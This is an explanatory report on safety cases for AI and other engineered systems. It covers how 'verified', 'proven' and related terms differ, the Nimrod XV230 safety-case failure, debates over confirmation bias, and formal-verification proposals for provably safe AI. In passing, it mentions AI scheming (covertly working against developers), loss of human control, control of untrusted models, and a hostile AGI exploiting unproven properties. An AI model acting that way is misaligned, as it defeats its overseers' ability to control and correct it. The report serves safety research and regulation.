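# Claims of "proven" and "verified" safety in AI developers' own safety cases, and the evidence a regulator would need

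## What a safety case is, and what "proven" and "verified" claim

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms, military aircraft and driverless vehicles, and in several of these industries a regulator must approve the case before an operator can get a licence. Since 2024, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to publish similar arguments about their own models. They sometimes call the result "proven" or "verified" safety. Both words have technical meanings that are narrower than most readers suppose.

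The most widely cited definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. Issue 6, as reproduced in ASEMS's *Safety Case*, an entry in the ministry's online safety guidance, calls for "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a stated application in a stated environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer must therefore argue for an outcome, namely that the risk is acceptable. Showing only that the design follows a standard, or that the tests were the best available, is not enough. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

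### The parts of a safety case, shown on a lift

The owner of a passenger lift in a six-storey office building wants to show that people can use it safely. The lift's limit is eight people or 630 kg. (The example and its figures are invented.) Her top-level claim, the statement she has to support, is that the lift is safe enough to carry up to eight people between the floors of this office building, with a service every six months. The building, its users and the service interval are the context for this claim. The same lift in a hospital, where porters push beds into it, would need a different claim and different support.

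She cannot test the top-level claim directly, so she splits it into lower claims that eight people weigh no more than 630 kg, that the brake and ropes hold a full car, that the car cannot move while a door is open, and that a mechanical catch stops the fall if the ropes fail. She supports each claim with evidence. For the brake, the evidence is the record of a test in which an engineer loaded the car with 788 kg, 125 per cent of the limit, and the brake held.

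These pieces are joined by warrants, the reasons why a piece of evidence or a lower claim supports the claim above it. Authors often leave warrants out because they seem obvious. But the four lower claims support the top-level claim only if they cover every credible way the lift could hurt someone, and they don't, because the owner has forgotten fire. The brake record needs a warrant too. It shows that the brake held on one day in March, but the claim is that the brake will hold until the next service, so the owner needs some reason to believe it won't wear out in six months. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) separate these two statements in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, a summary of their method for building such cases. They call the first the measured claim, which records what the evidence is, and the one above it the useful claim, which states what the evidence means. An AI developer makes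 the same step when moving from a test score to a statement about how a model will behave in use.

Evidence also differs in weight. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby list, due to the statistician I. J. Good, is log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)], the logarithm of how many times likelier the evidence E is if the claim C is true than if C is false. Suppose that a sound brake passes the 788 kg test 99 times in 100 and a worn brake 5 times in 100. A pass is then about 20 times likelier with a sound brake, so it is good evidence that the brake is sound. A pass with an empty car would also be recorded as "passed", but a worn brake might pass that test 90 times in 100. The ratio would then drop to 1.1 and its logarithm would be close to zero, making the test nearly worthless as evidence.

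A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step of the argument. Suppose a courier firm rents the top floor and its staff bring loaded trolleys into the lift. A limit of eight people no longer keeps the weight under 630 kg. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) sets out how to deal with such a doubt. Until someone has investigated it, the doubted claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, up to the top. If the investigation confirms the doubt, the owner must change the argument and possibly the lift, for instance by fitting a sensor that keeps an overloaded car from leaving. If the lift already has such a sensor, she can refute the doubt, though a reviewer may then raise a second defeater by asking when the sensor was last calibrated. She may also openly accept the danger as a residual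 risk if she can justify treating it as insignificant.

Bloomfield and colleagues want developers to search deliberately for defeaters, to guard against confirmation bias, and to keep the resolved ones on file for later reviewers. The search matters because their software checks whether the claims fit together but treats every step of reasoning as sound until somebody attaches a doubt to it. A diagram without open defeaters may therefore represent a strong case or one that nobody has seriously challenged.

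Engineers usually draw these arguments as trees, in one of two notations. Claims-Argument-Evidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby use, has a node for each claim, step of argument and item of evidence. A step typically also has a side-claim stating the condition it depends on. In the lift case, the side-claim would be that the list of dangers is complete.

Researchers at the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a UK engineering association, defines its symbols. Claims are "goals" in rectangles, the reasoning that links them is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and references to evidence are "solutions" in circles. Separate symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications, and a hollow diamond under a claim means the author has not yet developed the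 argument for it. The standard also states that drawing an argument in the notation does not establish that the argument is true.

### Six words that readers confuse

A safety case draws on several kinds of checking, and public statements about safety tend to use their names interchangeably. The table distinguishes them by what the checker compares and who usually does the checking.

| Word | What the checker compares | Who usually does it | On the lift |
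|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | Behaviour under set conditions, with an expected result | The developer or a hired laboratory | The brake held 788 kg |
| Verified | The system, with its written specification | Often the developer's own engineers | The brake meets the written demand for 125 per cent of the limit |
| Validated | The specification and the system, with what people need in actual use | The developer, with users or the buyer | Office staff, wheelchair users and couriers can all ride safely |
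| Proven | A mathematical model of the system, with a formally stated property | Mathematicians or engineers, with proof-checking software | In the model of the controller, no sequence of commands moves the car with a door open |
| Audited | Records and practices, with agreed criteria | An auditor inside or outside the company | The service log matches the six-month schedule |
| Certified | The findings of an assessment, with a named standard | A body that issues a certificate, normally an independent one | An inspection body attests that the lift meets the lift standard |

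The difference between verification and validation causes the most trouble. The main definition of *verification* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes from the quality standard ISO 9000, and is confirmation, by objective evidence, "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The entry for *validation* is almost the same, except that the requirements are those "for a specific intended use or application". If the specification for the lift never mentioned trolleys, an engineer can truthfully say the lift is verified even though it is dangerous in a building full of couriers. For an AI model, the specification may itself be the weak point, because a developer who writes "the model refuses dangerous requests" still has to decide which requests are dangerous.

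Standards bodies also use the words inconsistently. NIST's entry for *independent verification and validation* swaps their meanings, so that an objective third party verifies that the requirements are correctly defined and validates that the system implements them. A glossary that the software company Squoring compiled from published standards quotes one that defines verification as "formal proof of program correctness", which is far stronger than a check against a list of requirements. A developer who writes "verified" may therefore mean that there is a mathematical proof or that a colleague checked the system against a specification, and a reader cannot tell which without seeing what the developer compared with what.

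The word "verified" alone also doesn't show who did the checking. SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, includes a definition of verification as "often an internal process". BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment*, a page by the British standards body on the international vocabulary for such checks, groups testing, verification, validation and certification under one heading and notes that a first, second or third party (the maker, the customer or an outsider) may do the work. An audit, too, can be anything from a colleague's review to an outside inspection with full access.

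Of the six words, "proven" is the strongest in mathematics and among the loosest in ordinary speech. In mathematics it means that a conclusion follows with certainty from stated assumptions, and the proof holds only for those assumptions and the model of the system they describe. In ordinary speech it may mean only that something has worked so far. Neither sense means "safe enough for this use". A proof about the lift's controller supports one lower claim but provides no evidence about the brake, the ropes or the trolleys.

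### Who writes, who reviews and who decides

Safety cases developed as part of regulation. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UK nuclear industry adopted them in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other British industries followed after their own disasters: offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people. Regulators moved from prescribing designs to setting goals. The operator, which knew the installation best, had to work out how to meet the goals and convince the regulator that it had.

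In the resulting process, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker uses it to say yes or no. In regulated industries, the reviewer should be independent, meaning they do not answer to the developer and can reach an adverse conclusion. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Buhl and colleagues report that for nuclear sites, petrochemical installations and rail operators, the regulator must approve the case before granting a licence to build or operate.

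The sequence does not guarantee a good result. Buhl and colleagues warn that review rests on judgement, so an inadequate case may sometimes pass, and that a regulator that relies on industry's knowledge may fail to build its own. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted safety cases because the approach looked sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works. Practitioners mostly believe that it does. Still, the second and third steps give someone outside the company the standing to object and the power to refuse.

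A self-published document is one that the developer, or someone acting for it, writes and releases without an outside body approving the content. Such a document may go through only the first step. A company can do better on its own. Buhl and colleagues sketch an internal procedure in which one team writes the case, a second team reviews it and senior managers decide. This is useful and may well catch errors, but everyone involved works for the same company, and outsiders do not normally learn what the second team objected to.

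In ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence distinguishes the safety case, which brings together all of a project's safety information, from the report that summarises its arguments. The document a company publishes as its safety case is usually only the summary, but a regulator can ask for the information behind it.

"Regulatory-grade" has no settled legal meaning. This report uses it to describe a safety case strong enough for an authority to rely on when granting or refusing permission. Refusal matters as much as permission, because a document that could only lead to approval would not help the authority decide. Such a case must at least make sense to someone who neither built the system nor profits from it.

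### System cards, risk reports and safety frameworks

AI developers publish several kinds of document that readers may take for safety cases. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, behaviour and safeguards at release. It can contain a lot of evidence but no argument that the evidence is sufficient. A risk report is closer to a safety case because it includes the developer's argument about how much risk its models pose. To make it a safety case, the developer would also have to state how much risk is acceptable, for which use and in which setting, and show that the model stays within that limit.

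Safety frameworks, by contrast, are company-wide policies in which a developer describes how it will test its models and what it will do if they become dangerous. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such policies. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need stronger protection. A developer might argue that its new model is safe because it falls below every threshold in its own policy. Buhl and colleagues accept this argument as the core of a safety case, but the developer must also justify the thresholds by explaining why a model that stays below them poses no unacceptable risk. Otherwise, the developer has verified the model against an unvalidated rule that it wrote itself.

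### How safety cases reached AI in 2024

In *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), Geoffrey Irving explained how the UK AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, planned to use safety cases. He adopted the Ministry of Defence's definition and noted that two developers' plans already mentioned something similar. Anthropic had proposed "affirmative cases" for models at a future, more dangerous level of capability, and Google DeepMind had listed a "safety case with red team validation", a red team being a group that tries to break the safeguards. Irving argued that, for the models of that year, tests showing that they lacked certain dangerous abilities were enough to rule out risks such as irreversible loss of human control. Nobody yet knew how to write a full safety case for much more advanced models, so the institute planned to publish sketches that would spell out the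 argument and guess at evidence that did not yet exist.

Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published a fuller account for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, later that year. Their illustration uses an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. They set the limit at a one-in-ten-million chance per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. No developer could confirm such a figure by watching a model in use, because that would take many millions of years. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on its warrants, especially the step from "the model failed these tests" to "the model cannot do this". Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sound for any real system.

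In December 2024 AISI released a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. It called the template a proof of concept and noted that a full case would also have to cover the organisation, for example whether it has a sound safety culture and properly trained staff. According to the list in its *Safety Cases*, AISI had added work by June 2025 on controlling untrusted models, alignment through debate between models, and safeguards against misuse.

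Developers have since produced arguments of their own. Google DeepMind has published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means covertly working against its developers. Anthropic publishes risk reports, some of which METR has reviewed. Driverless-vehicle companies also write safety cases, in a form closer to that of older industries.

Researchers disagree about whether a safety case for a general-purpose model can meet the original definition, which requires a given application in a given environment. Habli and colleagues object that the new work on frontier AI examines what a model can do apart from any particular place of use, whereas harm depends on the people, software and equipment around the model. Buhl and colleagues read "operational context" more broadly, so that it covers who can reach the model, by what means and behind which safeguards.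 Their reading is workable for a question such as whether a model can give useful help to a bomb-maker, because that danger is present wherever the model is used. It is much less convincing for a hospital that wants to use the same model to recommend treatments. The hospital would still need a case for its own use of the model, just as a lift needs a safety case even if its motor already has one.

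## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed the hazard

The UK Ministry of Defence, whose definition of a safety case AI researchers later borrowed, accepted a safety case that failed to prevent a fatal accident. On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Nimrod MR2 reconnaissance aircraft of the Royal Air Force (RAF), caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Enemy fire was not involved. The ministry had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before, which listed the hazard that destroyed XV230 and rated it "Tolerable".

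The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In its executive summary, reprinted online as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a compartment low in the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so he could identify only the probable source of the fuel, but he had no doubt that the duct ignited it. The manufacturers had created the danger in stages, fitting one hot-air duct in about 1969, a connected one in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The crew could not reach the compartment in flight, and it had no automatic fire suppression.

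### Who wrote the case and who signed it

BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that built the Nimrod, did the first two phases of the safety case from 2001, assessing and categorising the hazards. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft, did the third phase and decided how serious the outstanding risks were. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a later speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the ministry had outsourced the case entirely. The Review's account is more exact, and the difference matters because the ministry's own staff made the last wrong decision.

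By the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", with some overlap. Many had only a vague recommendation of further work. BAE Systems gave the impression at the meetings that it had finished the job, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose to its customer how much was unfinished. Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot-air ducts, was both open and unclassified. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and afterwards rated H73 as tolerable. According to Army Technology, a defence news site, the team's former leader told the inquest that it had graded an explosion in the compartment containing the ducts "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

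QinetiQ was supposed to catch mistakes like this, but it never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, and signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the company's reports. The project team had also failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

The signature was no evidence that the safety case was sound by I. J. Good's measure, because an adviser who signs without reading is as likely to sign an unsound case as a sound one. The signature may have done harm if it gave anyone a reason not to examine the case themselves.

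BAE Systems later accepted full responsibility for failings in its procedures and apologised, in a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blames carelessness, but also the assumption among most of those involved that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The analysis then became paperwork to support a conclusion they already held.

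Thirty years of flying is weak evidence that a rare combination of events won't happen, because an aircraft with this flaw could fly for decades before fuel reached the duct in the wrong place. The record also included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, which had come to seem normal. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still going on, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thinks this should have been a "wake up call". By then the aircraft were also older and flying more demanding operations, so the early part of the record came from conditions that no longer applied.

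The people at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, were best placed to notice these problems, but according to Haddon-Cave none of them helped to write the safety case and very few knew it existed. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, with too little supervision. Its parent organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years, and Haddon-Cave argues that financial targets had replaced airworthiness as the first priority.

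### The Review's recommendations

Haddon-Cave lists a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Many of the cases were far too long, sometimes to justify the consultants' invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. When an aircraft was old, authors searched decades of design documents and described it as designed, ignoring wear. Auditors checked that people had followed the process but did not examine the substance. A former railway inspector had made a similar complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

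The Review recommends that the ministry keep safety cases but write them in-house, with maintainers and operators playing a major role. Each type of aircraft should have one concise case, owned by the regulator and backed by a single register of risks. The cases should be accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start from the risks instead of assuming safety. His proposed definition requires only "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at York, had similarly advised him that, because no system is absolutely safe, authors should argue that the risks are under control and say where more work is needed.

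Haddon-Cave (2009) noted with approval in *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued that December, that the UK Ministry of Defence had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new name did not last, and the ministry's guidance still uses the term "safety case" and describes the concept as best practice.

The Nimrod Review recommends writing safety cases in-house, which brings in people who know the system but doesn't make the reviewers independent. For independence, it recommends a new airworthiness authority outside the project teams. An AI company that writes its own safety case has followed only the first recommendation.

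### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a professor of engineering at MIT, thinks the problem lies deeper than bad practice. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. She objects that writing such an argument invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and to overlook or discount the rest. The author collects reasons for the conclusion, and no step in the work requires them to look for reasons against it. The bias can also spread to the regulator, who is supposed to counter it but reads the case as its author framed it.

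She proposes reversing the task, so that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe and report what they find. Reviewers have since applied this approach to Google DeepMind's safety case about scheming. On the Nimrod, engineers would have started by asking how fuel could reach a hot surface. A 30-year flying record does not answer that question, though they could easily cite it to argue that the aircraft is safe. Haddon-Cave makes much the same complaint when he calls military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies.

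Haddon-Cave wrote that a Nimrod safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, although the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* cites his Review as finding that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the accident. In 2017 he still called safety cases "invaluable", while warning that they can become a "comfort blanket".

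Some engineers doubt that the bias is specific to safety cases. Ladkin (2014) asked in a mailing-list exchange, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the US regulator don't suffer badly from it too. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a thread on the same list, knew companies that had submitted the same arguments for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and saw no systematic difference in how assessors treated them. These are experienced people's impressions rather than measurements, though Leveson's argument doesn't include a measured rate of bias either.

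Peter Wilkinson gives the fullest reply in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He helped build the offshore safety regimes of Britain and Australia, so he is defending his own work. He accepts that confirmation bias is a danger and says this is why both regimes rely on a regulator to challenge each case rigorously. He finds most of Leveson's recommendations sensible but says mature regimes already follow them. He thinks she relies too heavily on the Nimrod, which he considers a seriously flawed example of a safety case regime.

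His point about the regulator is strong, but it narrows his defence of safety cases. The Nimrod's project team and adviser did not seriously challenge the safety case, and a developer that publishes its own may face no serious challenge either. His dismissal of the Nimrod example is less convincing, because if advocates set aside every failure as a badly run safety case, no accident could count against the method.

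Later work on safety case methods has moved towards Leveson's position. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, requires authors to consider everything that could go wrong, in the system and in the argument, so thoroughly that no new information would change the assessment. The search for defeaters, or doubts, in Assurance 2.0 follows the same idea. This makes her remedy part of the safety case, though the people searching for doubts may still be those who want the system to be judged safe.

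### Fallacies in real safety arguments

Confirmation bias should appear in safety arguments as steps that look persuasive only to someone who already accepts the conclusion. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning of any kind. They found eight public safety arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. Two of the researchers read each argument separately, marked the reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a joint list.

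| Safety argument | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically in European airspace | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing European airspace as a single system | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common fault in the first argument was evidence that was irrelevant to the claim it was meant to support. One claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight-crew training was valid, but only one of the four supporting statements concerned validity. The other three were that the authors had specified various parts of the training, which is another example of the gap between verification and validation. In the third argument, the authors reasoned that the whole airspace would be safe if each region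 was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

The waste-storage case came out best. Even there, its authors claimed to have treated uncertainties conservatively but gave no evidence for it.

Greenwell and colleagues conclude that fallacies are prevalent in safety arguments, but their three hand-picked examples cannot establish this. Two of the three were preliminary studies, and most of the faults in the first came from one repeated inference. The researchers judged the form of the arguments and did not assess whether the systems were safe, so the faults they found do not show that any system was unsafe.

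The disagreement between the two reviewers may be the more useful result. In the first argument, only 4 of the 29 faults appear on both lists. This is partly because reviewer A stopped marking the repeated inference after a few instances, but the two also marked entirely different passages as ambiguous. Evidently, a single competent reviewer can miss a lot. Adding reviewers is expensive because people still do this work by hand and need costly expertise, as Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*.

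Greenwell and colleagues drew on their survey and five general lists of fallacies to compile a checklist of 33 that can occur in safety arguments. One is arguing from ignorance, which means treating the absence of known problems as proof that there are none when nobody has searched hard enough for them. The checklist leaves out deliberate deception because the researchers assumed that safety arguments do not contain it. A reviewer who checked only the logic of the Nimrod case would therefore have needed another way to learn what BAE Systems had not disclosed, starting with reading the company's reports.

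### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Both sides have made claims about accident rates that they do not support with data. Wilkinson quotes Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates", and objects that she gives no source. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, claims the opposite, that major accidents in the North Sea stopped once safety cases were introduced. Wilkinson cites official British figures against Leveson, but by his own account these start in the late 1990s and the safety case regime began early in that decade, so they can't show what changed when it was introduced.

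Even a complete series would be hard to interpret. Major disasters are rare, so a decade without one may be luck. Figures on everyday injuries are plentiful but do not track the risk of a large explosion. The offshore industry also changed in other ways after the Piper Alpha disaster. Lord Cullen, who also led the inquiry into that disaster, recommended keeping some prescriptive rules alongside the new safety cases. Nobody has found a way to isolate the effect of the safety cases.

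Wilkinson's best evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra on the perceived benefits and drawbacks of the British offshore regime. Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views on safety culture were mixed though generally positive, and some companies questioned whether the benefit justified the cost. The review is evidence of what people in the industry believed about a regime in which a regulator could refuse a safety case.

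Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at York, concede that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They reject other criticisms as resting on false premises, for example that developers only write the case at the end of a project. Work on the Nimrod's case, however, began more than 30 years after the first aircraft entered service. Habli and his colleagues add that few safety activities have good evidence that they work or are worth their cost. That is a fair defence against anyone who would replace safety cases with another untested method, but a regulator still has no accident statistics to justify relying on safety cases.

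## "Provably safe" AI: what a mathematical proof covers

Some researchers want AI developers to support their safety claims with mathematical proofs, which a computer can check without accident statistics or a reviewer's judgement. Engineers already use proofs, in a practice called formal verification, to show that a program meets its written specification. Such a proof assumes that its model of the program's surroundings is accurate and that the hardware and tools work as expected. Someone still has to show by other means that these assumptions hold.

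### A proof about a lift door

In a simple model of the office lift described earlier, the door is either open or closed and the car is either moving or stopped. The controller accepts the commands "open", "close", "start" and "stop". It ignores "start" unless the door is closed and "open" unless the car is stopped. The specification is that the car never moves with the door open.

The lift begins with the car stopped, so the specification holds at first. The engineer then checks that no command can break it. "Start" works only when the door is closed, "open" works only when the car is stopped, "close" leaves the door closed, and "stop" leaves the car stopped. The specification therefore holds after one command, and by the same reasoning after two or any other number. No finite set of tests could cover every sequence of commands, because there are infinitely many.

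The proof is correct, but the lift may still hurt someone because the specification or the model may be wrong. This specification allows the car to stop half a metre above the floor and open its door. The model would be wrong if, for instance, it treated the door as closed whenever the sensor reported it closed, because a dirty sensor can give a false reading.

An engineer can also make mistakes when translating the safety manual into a formula. The manual might require a closed and locked door, for example, and the engineer might leave out the lock. Finally, the controller depends on components that nobody has proved anything about. If the relay that powers the motor sticks, the car may move regardless of what the controller commands.

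### Experience with verified software

The best-known verified program of this kind is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its developers proved that the code follows its specification. When they published the proof in 2009, they stated that they had assumed the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware were correct.

The proof was still useful despite these assumptions. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme she directs, Ammann reports that verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained red-team attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. She adds that the effort of proving has historically scaled poorly with system size.

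Pedro Fonseca and colleagues later looked for bugs in verified distributed systems, programs that run across several networked computers. They found serious ones, mostly at the interface between verified and unverified code, and traced them to false assumptions. A regulator who receives a proof should therefore start with the list of assumptions.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed extending formal proof to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. Such a system would be allowed to run only as "proof-carrying code", a program that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it will meet a given specification when run. Chips would not run code without a valid proof. Secure hardware in drones, DNA synthesisers and other dangerous devices would check that an action met agreed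 rules before carrying it out. A terrorist trying to use AI to make and spread a virus would then face a barrier at every stage, from designing the virus to flying the drones.

The proposal relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker only 300 lines long. People could let an untrusted AI write both the program and its proof, as long as it did not write the checker.

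Tegmark and Omohundro expect the program that finally runs to be ordinary code rather than a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. AI tools would extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as that code. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described doing this for a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool produced equivalent Python code, and his team then proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. He called it a toy example, and addition is far simpler than what a language model does.

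Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that their approach is the only path to controllable AGI. Gödel's completeness theorem states that anything true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a hostile AGI may find it. This follows only if the axioms describe the actual machine completely. Otherwise, the lack of a proof shows only that the property fails in some possible machine that fits the axioms, which may not be the actual one. If the axioms are wrong, a property can also have a valid proof and still fail in reality.

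### The "Guaranteed Safe AI" framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-authored, describes a broader family of approaches. Each has a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier can check its outputs.

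Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which means having no world model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, and a model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3. They rank specifications on a similar scale, whose top level would encode everything people might want in every context. They acknowledge that even a rule against "harmful" advice from a chatbot would be difficult to formalise, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases.

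The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of failure rather than a proof that failure is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate how an unreliable world model weakens such a guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps of operation, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The real system should then meet the specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this minimum is about 90 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 1,000. The proof does not supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from observation or expert judgement, and any error in that estimate carries through to the final figure.

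### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson criticised both proposals in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He thinks formal verification is very unlikely to produce strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Omohundro has replied to him, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* is a reply from one of the framework's co-authors.

Dickson's basic premise is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world isn't one. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not cause a failure. Their guarantee did not cover the descent, or even a defective transistor in the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software, so perfect software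 would still leave about 80 per cent of it.

The framework's defender answers that a world model can be cautious without being exact. For example, a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature may be right without predicting the temperature itself. During operation, a monitor can compare observations with the model and hand control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. Omohundro adds that physics and engineering already supply precise models of many things, and that engineers would design new systems to be verifiable instead of trying to verify existing ones. These replies address the objection that models are never perfect, but someone must still show that the real system stays within the model's limits, which takes measurements as well as mathematics.

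Dickson also argues that the worst threats are too complex to model. He thinks that proving a virus harmless to people would require simulating it inside a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The data needed to set up such a simulation are also missing, since mapping a millionth of a human brain took Google's scientists years and produced 1.4 petabytes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, compared the advances in biology needed for such proofs to a thousand years of progress.

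The reply proposes an easier test, in which researchers would check whether any of the virus's proteins could interact with proteins on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which its proponent accepts for the sake of caution. This is more realistic than simulating a body, but it would show only that the virus cannot enter a human cell, not that it is harmless. As Dickson points out, someone could also use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell.

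The two sides also disagree about how strong the promised guarantees are. Dickson thinks advocates promise failure rates of zero. This is a fair reading of Tegmark and Omohundro, who write of hardware that makes violations physically impossible. It is less fair to Dalrymple and colleagues, who accept bounds on probability. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Dickson draws a different lesson from structural engineering, where engineers use models to estimate failure but do not treat the estimates as guarantees.

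Another objection matters particularly to regulators. Dickson asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser would know that their machine is the one the proof describes, even if the proof is correct. The user of a chatbot on a distant server has even less evidence. The framework's defender suggests linking the proof to the system cryptographically, on tamper-resistant hardware. In 2026 Ammann still listed this as an open problem, noting that an outside party needs good reason to trust that a proof concerns the system in question.

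The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Dickson supports verifying the code that runs power plants and water treatment works. His opponent thinks the framework is best suited to well-understood areas, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. So neither side expects a proof of safety soon for the AI products that most people use.

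### What has changed by 2026

Dickson expected AI to help find proofs but doubted that it would soon help much with modelling and specification. He was right about the proofs. The reply to Dickson reported that the best success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness in AI reasoning, cites a 2025 system that reached 95.08 per cent. A small, trusted program checked every step of that system's proofs and would have rejected any invalid step.

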